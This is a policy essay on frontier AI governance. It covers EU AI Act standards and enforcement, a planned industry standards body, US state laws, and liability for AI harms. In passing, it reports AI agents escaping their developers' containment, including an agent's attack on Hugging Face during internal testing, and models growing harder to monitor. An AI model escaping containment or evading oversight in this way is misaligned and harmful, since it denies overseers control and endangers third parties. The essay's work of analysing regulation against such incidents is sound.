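A firm that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. A firm may choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the EU AI Act.

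Governments can also write a standard into their purchase contracts. Cihon reports that the US Defense Department cites standards in its requests for bids and later uses them to judge the contractor's performance. Such contract terms also apply to foreign sellers, without a court having to act abroad. But individual managers decide whether to use a standard, and may remove the parts they consider irrelevant.

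An insurer can charge a firm a lower premium, or cover a risk it would otherwise refuse, if the firm meets a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This combination gives the insurer a reason to audit carefully, because it pays if the agent causes a loss. The reward for meeting the standard is small, however, because a discount cannot exceed the premium.

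Courts may treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Ignoring the standard makes a negligence claim harder to defend, but a firm can still lose after following it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court rejected the argument that most of the industry did without them. AI firms therefore cannot count on avoiding liability by writing a lax standard and following it.

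The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can spread a standard between countries. Members must base their product regulations on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal such as safety. Peru won a case against the EU under this requirement in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name.

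The agreement would do less for AI safety. It doesn't oblige a country to regulate. It covers products and the way they are made but not basic research, and scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. Governments also seldom litigate. Cihon notes that by 2015 they had notified the WTO of some 25,000 measures but had brought only six disputes. The rule could even work against safety, because a country whose requirements went beyond a weak SC 42 standard might have to justify them to its trading partners.

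A legislature can also make a standard compulsory. On November 10, 2026, Australia announced it would do this for frontier AI firms operating there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law or said which firms it would cover.

### Europe's late standards

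The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. adamleonsmith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no international standard to build on.

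In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. If the Enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the Formal Vote and publish the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the Enquiry can then be addressed only in the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

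The Commission announced the first result, EN 18286, as a harmonised standard on October 19, 2026, about 41 months after its request. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), firms that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. This is only one of the duties that apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

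By then the EU had postponed those duties. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers blamed late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market when its date arrives is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so the delay also means more systems may never have to comply.

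The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only once the standards or other support were ready, but Parliament and the member states wisely fixed the dates instead. If a law's duties begin only when a standard is ready, the regulated companies that help write the standard gain from every month of delay. With fixed dates, they must comply even if the standard is late, and without it they have no presumption of conformity.

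### The Code of Practice

The high-risk duties depend on how a system is used, so they have little to do with a race to train the most capable models. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. No harmonised standard for these rules was ready, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, and the final text appeared in July 2025, just over nine months after drafting began.

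The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A firm that signs it must assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. The firm sets its own levels, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but under the Code a regulator can examine them.

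By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected that the rest, especially the copyright rules, would harm innovation. No Chinese developer had signed.

The Act applies to every provider that puts a model on the European market, whether or not it signs the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, though it does not give them the full presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Meta, which refused to sign, has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine general-purpose AI providers.

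### A brokers' regulator as a model

The United States has no equivalent law forcing frontier firms to follow a standard. It has an industry group, a government testing centre and a plan for something stronger.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, publishes advice on testing and helps members share information about threats. It cannot fine a member or block a release. xAI is the only major frontier lab outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

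The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* explains that CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates frontier models. Firms give it access by agreement, and it cannot block a release. Its director left in July 2026 after three months in the job. That month the White House sent frontier firms a draft standards framework for comment, but the public had not seen it by the end of July, according to Lau and colleagues.

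NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which prepares "zero drafts" of standards and passes them to private standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. This could save these bodies time at the start, but they still have to hold their own votes.

In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would have a board with a majority of independent members and would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. Frontier firms would fund it and submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had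 proved reliable, any model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. The Trump administration considered an independent regulator of this kind in July, but then told the companies to reach industry consensus first. In September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three firms were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

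| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary tests at first, compulsory later | Voluntary |
| **Government role** | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | US government backing | None at launch |
| **Cost of a breach** | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Loss of the US market, once tests are compulsory | No legal penalty |

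A broker obeys FINRA because expulsion would bar it from doing business with the public, but a firm that left SAFA could go on selling its models. SAFA could therefore help in an assurance game, where each firm would hold back if it knew its rivals would too, by showing firms what their rivals do. It would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm gains by racing whatever its rivals do.

SAFA could still supply the common audit method that the White House Accord lacks. It would set qualifications for independent auditors and define how voluntary commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The firms were also debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because some doubted that CAISI had the resources.

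Giving a private body the power to block models would raise a constitutional question. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises an article on this question by the law professor Kevin Frazier. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a broker before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A government agency might likewise have to confirm an AI body's refusals before they took effect, and it would need enough technical knowledge to do so quickly.

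### Capture, delay and rival standards

If three leading firms fund a standards body and help choose its leaders, they can write rules that suit themselves, for instance by treating their existing practices as sufficient. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

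Formal standards bodies have a similar problem. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to do more to make the work on AI standards transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

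The usual reply is that the companies know the technology best. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should work out the rules, and that self-regulation has often succeeded in new industries. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let their engineers draft the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger the public should accept. The article also quotes a law professor who observes that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government away, as the critics fear.

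The slowness of standards bodies is harder to fix. A three-year ISO project lasts twice as long as the 18-month takeoff in Gan's baseline, so the standard could be published after the danger it was meant to control has appeared. The Code of Practice shows that experts can work faster when a regulator sets the deadline and no national bodies have to vote. Standards bodies could also set the testing procedure and leave the list of tests to a smaller group that revises it every few months, although that group would hold much of the power.

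In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on best practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it does not want to make these practices compulsory. The institute is also looking at risks that arise while firms are still developing a model, the area where Cihon expected the market to do least.

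Chinese and Western standards may also diverge. Cihon cites observers who thought China had designed national standards for cloud computing and industrial software to favour domestic firms, and notes that nobody had challenged them at the WTO. Since September 2025 China has enforced its own compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content. But a Chinese government institute called in 2018 for universal standards on AI safety, and China and Western countries all vote in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards.

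A race slows if American and Chinese firms each face a strict limit, even under different standards, provided each side can compare the results. Bodies that only one side recognises are a bigger problem. Hassabis wants his tests to cover Chinese models but has not explained how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit their models. The body could refuse to approve a model, but a government would have to keep it off the American market, which is difficult if anyone can download it.

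## Regulators that reach foreign firms through market access

A government that can keep a product off its market can also set conditions of sale for firms it has no power to inspect. Car makers have worked under such conditions for decades. A Japanese company that sells cars in Germany has to meet European crash rules, even if it builds them all in Japan.

A regulator can set conditions of sale for every firm that sells in its market, wherever the firm is based, so one rule can cover both American and Chinese developers. The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt to do this for AI.

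### Whom the AI Act reaches

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include first making a model available in the EU through a download, a cloud service, an app or a connection to other companies' software. It can also include using a model only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service the firm provides to others. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

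All providers must keep technical documents, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once a firm has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the leading ones.

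The threshold is low for frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass it in about three days. The Act therefore covers every frontier firm that sells in Europe, including those that publish their models for free, because its open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose AI models from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling there. This gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a contact in Europe. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. But any fine is imposed on the provider, so the representative does little to help collect it if the provider has no money in Europe.

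### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for its own tests, and it can impose fines. Article 93 also lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a firm offers during talks to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

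Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the firm acted intentionally or negligently and must hear the firm's defence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Two details weaken these powers. First, the cap on fines depends on last year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing firm. A firm that sold $10 billion last year and is on course for $40 billion this year risks a fine of at most $300 million instead of $1.2 billion. Second, the Act says the Commission may "request" that a firm withdraw a model. The penalty for refusing is another fine under the same cap, though the Commission could presumably fine a firm again if it kept refusing.

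### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' escapes before making them public in July. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a channel for whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

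The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, a Saturday. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included several Chinese companies, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*.

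In September a European Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months to examine Anthropic's model.

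Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, met the scientific panel on October 9 and then confirmed publicly that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 6 the office sent both firms more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the firms had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

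KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on November 24. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not yet fined a model provider or restricted a model.

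A separate ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2. The same day, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps on their services that create such images (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). A regulator that cannot find an app's developer can still put pressure on the store that distributes it. This method could also be useful in a race at the frontier, though the ban itself has little to do with one.

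The European Commission's other digital cases have taken longer than these four months of letters. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

### What a breach would cost

Suppose a firm has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. By skipping a required risk assessment, the firm can release a model two months early and raise its sales by 30% during those months, which brings in an extra $2 billion. If half of that is profit, the firm gains $1 billion. If the firm thinks it has a 20% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is only $0.24 billion. The breach is profitable unless that chance is above 83%.

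The firm would lose more if it could not sell in Europe at all. If Europe provides a fifth of its turnover at the same profit margin, each year of exclusion costs it $4 billion.

| If the firm is caught, it loses | Total loss | Expected loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum fine | $1.2 billion | $0.24 billion |
| The fine and six months of European sales | $3.2 billion | $0.64 billion |
| The fine and a year of European sales | $5.2 billion | $1.04 billion |

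With these invented figures, the breach would be profitable unless the firm expected to be excluded for more than 11 months. A ban on one model would probably exclude the firm for less time, because it could replace the model. If a compliant successor were ready after four months, the expected loss would be only $0.51 billion. A ban on the firm's next models would be a much stronger deterrent, but the Act gives the Commission no clear power to impose one.

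Exclusion could cost a firm more than the table suggests if its customers move to a rival and stay there. It would also hurt European companies that had built products on the firm's model, and it could provoke the US government. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A firm may therefore doubt that the Commission would exclude it.

The Commission has fined foreign companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. In May it fined Temu, a shopping platform with a Chinese parent company, €200 million. By October Temu had agreed to a plan to fix some of the problems, with an independent audit (Fakti.bg's *EC*).

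Exclusion can also work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. But OpenAI lost little by making those changes, and a firm would resist longer if the regulator wanted it to give up a lead over its rivals.

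### The Brussels effect

A firm that changes its product for Europe may find it easiest to sell the new version everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". For example, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that a regulator can set global rules in this way if five conditions hold.

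A regulator needs a large market to influence foreign firms through market access. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and most companies would not give them up to avoid some testing and paperwork. A firm in a race might stay out of the EU, at least for a few months, if complying would let a rival get ahead.

The EU also needs the capacity to enforce its rules. The AI Office is growing, but it had to wait for access to a leading model and learned of some incidents from newspapers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

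The third condition is the political will to set strict rules. The AI Act is strict about documentation and risk assessment, but it does not limit how fast a firm may develop its models, so firms that apply its rules worldwide do not take on such a limit.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule's targets cannot easily move out of its reach. The Act largely meets this condition because it applies based on where customers are. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Dubai, it would still have to comply to sell in Paris. Training is easier to move, because firms do not have to do it in Europe.

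Finally, it must be impractical for the firm to make a separate version for the strict market. A frontier model is so expensive to train that no firm is likely to train a second one for Europe. If European law requires better testing or protection against theft, customers elsewhere benefit too. Release dates and product features are much easier to vary by country.

The Act is therefore likely to spread tests and safety documents, but unlikely to spread delays. In 2022 the researchers Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would have a Brussels effect, especially on large American companies that sell "high-risk" systems. The EU has postponed most of those rules, so it is too early to judge their prediction.

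### Products held back from Europe

Suppose the EU required three months of safety testing before a model could go on sale there. A firm could comply and still race as fast as before by releasing the model in the United States immediately and in Europe three months later.

AI firms already delay or withhold some models in certain markets. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, studied 375 language model releases between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% were delayed or withheld in Britain. Regulation was the main reason in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU.

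Most of these cases concerned data protection law, and much of the period came before the AI Act, so the study can't be used to judge the Act's effects. It does show that firms can treat Europe separately. But about nine in ten releases reached the EU on time, so firms usually found the market worth the effort.

Apple has gone further and varied a product by device, withholding its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU while planning to offer it there on Macs. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act and said the Commission had rejected its proposals for a European version (Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*). The assistant was available at launch in Britain but not in China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

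A developer may be unable to withdraw a model it has made free for anyone to download. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the underlying model and run it. A developer that gives its models away may also have little European income to lose. The European Commission could press European companies that host such a model or build it into their products, but it could not recall the copies on private computers.

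### Dangerous work before any sale

Much of the race takes place inside firms, as they train and test models and use them to build the next ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the definition does not cover models in testing. On that reading, it would not cover the model in the Hugging Face attack, which was mostly an unreleased one in an internal test.

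Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it may cover models kept in-house. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their sale and use (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Recital 97, in the Act's introduction, says such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

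As a compromise, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This would let the Commission punish a firm whose containment failed, but it would do much less to prevent the failure, because the AI Office could not check the containment beforehand. A careless firm whose agents happened to stay inside the test environment would face no penalty.

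Bloomberg's sources describe a broader theory, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then examine the precautions the firm should have taken before the escape. The theory fits the wording of Article 55 better, but a court would still have to decide whether the article covers a model the firm never sold. The Commission's position is stronger if the model was an early version of one on sale, because the Commission treats different stages of a model's development as the same model.

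Recursive self-improvement is an even harder case. When Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build its successor, it is restraining a use of the model that no customer sees. The Commission could argue that a model used to build next year's product is essential to that product and therefore already on the market under the Commission's guidelines. No court has ruled on this argument, and a firm would certainly contest it.

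### American states and the dispute over federal law

A government can regulate firms based in its territory whether or not they sell there. California is both a huge market and home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

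Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 clearly covers work inside the firm. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. But the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified.

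SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of sales for the firm with $40 billion in annual turnover. The law can therefore do more to inform the public and rival firms than to deter violations. It also makes a firm's own safety promises enforceable, though the firm may rewrite them if it publishes and explains the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned firms from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and bring the text closer to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

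US states can also set conditions of sale for goods from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. Congress can still override state laws, and the main dispute now is whether it should do so for AI.

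In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It would require frontier firms to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review.

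By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The June draft would bar states from setting stricter rules than federal law, while the rewritten bill would allow them to. A bar would spare developers from following many different state laws, which matters most to smaller ones. But it would also stop states from acting when Congress is slow, as it has been to a great degree. Allowing stricter state laws is better for restraining a race, provided that the states do not make contradictory demands. The largest firms all sell in California, so a stricter law there would bind them all.

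Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which helps the rewritten bill. But they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto the bill if it passes. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

None of these laws would let the government stop a dangerous model from going on sale. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for that power.

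### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically about frontier models. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful ones, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement. It can do so before release, which the EU has found difficult, but a firm that refuses access breaks no law.

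China makes market access depend on government approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The checks largely concern political content. China's AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but only as guidance. Like the EU's definition, the Chinese rules leave out research and development that a firm does not offer to the public.

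OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese government cannot pressure them by threatening their sales there. The US government has a similar problem with Chinese developers that give their models away. Europe is a large market with demand for products from both countries, so the EU is better placed than either government to apply one rule to both countries' firms.

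### Do firms move, and do rules get weaker?

Evidence from environmental law suggests that people often exaggerate the risk of strict rules driving companies abroad. In a 2017 review, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules affected trade and where companies put their factories, but that the effect was small compared with other influences. AI may be different because a training run is easier to move than a steelworks.

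Some companies limit a law's reach by changing which of their legal entities contracts with users. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one. European users still got the new rights, but Facebook avoided a legal duty to extend them to the others.

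There is little sign so far that frontier firms have relocated because of AI safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco almost a year after SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence because the law requires little that they were not already doing. A binding limit on training would be a much better test, but nobody has imposed one.

Strict rules can also spread from one jurisdiction to others. In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel described this as the "California effect". California's limits on car emissions had become a model for other states and eventually for federal law. Car makers that already met the limits had less reason to oppose them elsewhere. Similarly, AI firms that already write safety frameworks for California and Europe may accept a federal law that requires such frameworks.

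New York weakened its AI bill until it resembled California's, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The FRONTIER Act, however, became stricter after the summer's incidents and the November election. None of these changes was a response to a frontier firm actually leaving, though fear of losing firms may have influenced New York and the EU.

How a regulator enforces a law also seems to affect whether and when firms release models. Britain kept a data protection law very similar to the EU's after Brexit, but firms delayed or withheld fewer models there. The study of releases attributes the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If so, the AI Office could prevent some delays by explaining early what it expects, without weakening its safety requirements.

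## Courts, liability and judgments across borders

People hurt by an AI system can sue its maker without waiting for a regulator to act. Tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, is America's default way of governing frontier AI, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The threat of damages can make a firm careful before anyone is hurt, but only if the firm expects victims to win and to collect. Winning and collecting are both harder when the victims live abroad.

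### How damages change a firm's decision

Suppose another month of testing costs a firm $100 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident from 4% to 1%. The testing reduces the expected harm by $150 million, so it is worth doing. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm will do it. If victims recover their losses only half the time, testing saves the firm just $75 million, and the firm will skip it.

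In a race, a firm that delays release for testing can lose profit to a rival, and liability for damages does not offset that loss. If the delay also shifts $80 million of profit to a rival, testing costs the firm $180 million but saves it only $150 million. The industry as a whole loses nothing from that shift, which is why even perfect liability left more risk in Gan's model than a common rule on speed did.

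Courts usually require victims to prove negligence, meaning that the firm was careless. American judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the example, the tests cost $100 million and would be expected to prevent $150 million in harm, so skipping them is negligent. But a real court would not know the 4% or the 1%. *Unsettled Law* (2024) adds that it is unclear which precautions are reasonable for a model with so many uses.

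Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Each additional dangerous model adds to the damages it can expect to pay, so it has a reason to slow down as well as to test. A careful firm that is liable only for negligence can train more of these models without adding to its expected damages, because it owes nothing for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

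American courts already apply strict liability to some "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that they should treat advanced AI the same way, because no developer can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that this could discourage open-source development and push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. A developer that is liable for what its customers do with a model may well prefer to sell the finished service itself.

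### Harm too large or too widely spread

If the firm in the example could pay only $2 billion, testing would save it at most $60 million, and it would skip the tests even if every victim won in court. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether a frontier firm could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Google could pay that much, but a younger developer might not be able to. Neither the firm's wealth nor its insurance would matter in a disaster that killed most of humanity.

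Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that insurers can cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends it for frontier developers, together with strict liability up to a limit, as in the nuclear industry. If the insurer could estimate the risk, the premium would make the firm pay for it in advance.

To address larger disasters, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest the same danger. A firm whose agent did $10 million of damage might pay extra because the same fault could have done $100 billion of damage. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional, and that such warning accidents could be hard to find. The constitutional objection is serious because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should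 seldom reach ten times the compensation, which would usually limit them to less than $100 million in this example. The paper prefers a government insurer that charges each developer according to its risk.

A loss spread over many people can be too small for any one of them to sue over. If ten million people lose $20 each, the total is $200 million, but none of them will hire a lawyer. A class action can combine their claims, though many countries restrict such suits.

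### Few rulings, and one attempt to stop development

Courts have mostly not yet decided who pays when an AI system acts against its maker's wishes, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* in The Indian Express. One of the rulings closest to this question came in May 2025, in a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

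Claimants can lose part of a case if they can't show that the conduct happened in the country where they sued. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copyright infringement, including for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped the training claim during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court rejected most of its remaining claims. A safety claim based on careless training could face the same problem if the law it relies on covers only domestic conduct.

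California's AB 316 stops a developer from arguing as a defence that the AI acted autonomously, though the developer can still dispute causation or foreseeability (Common Dreams, *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*).

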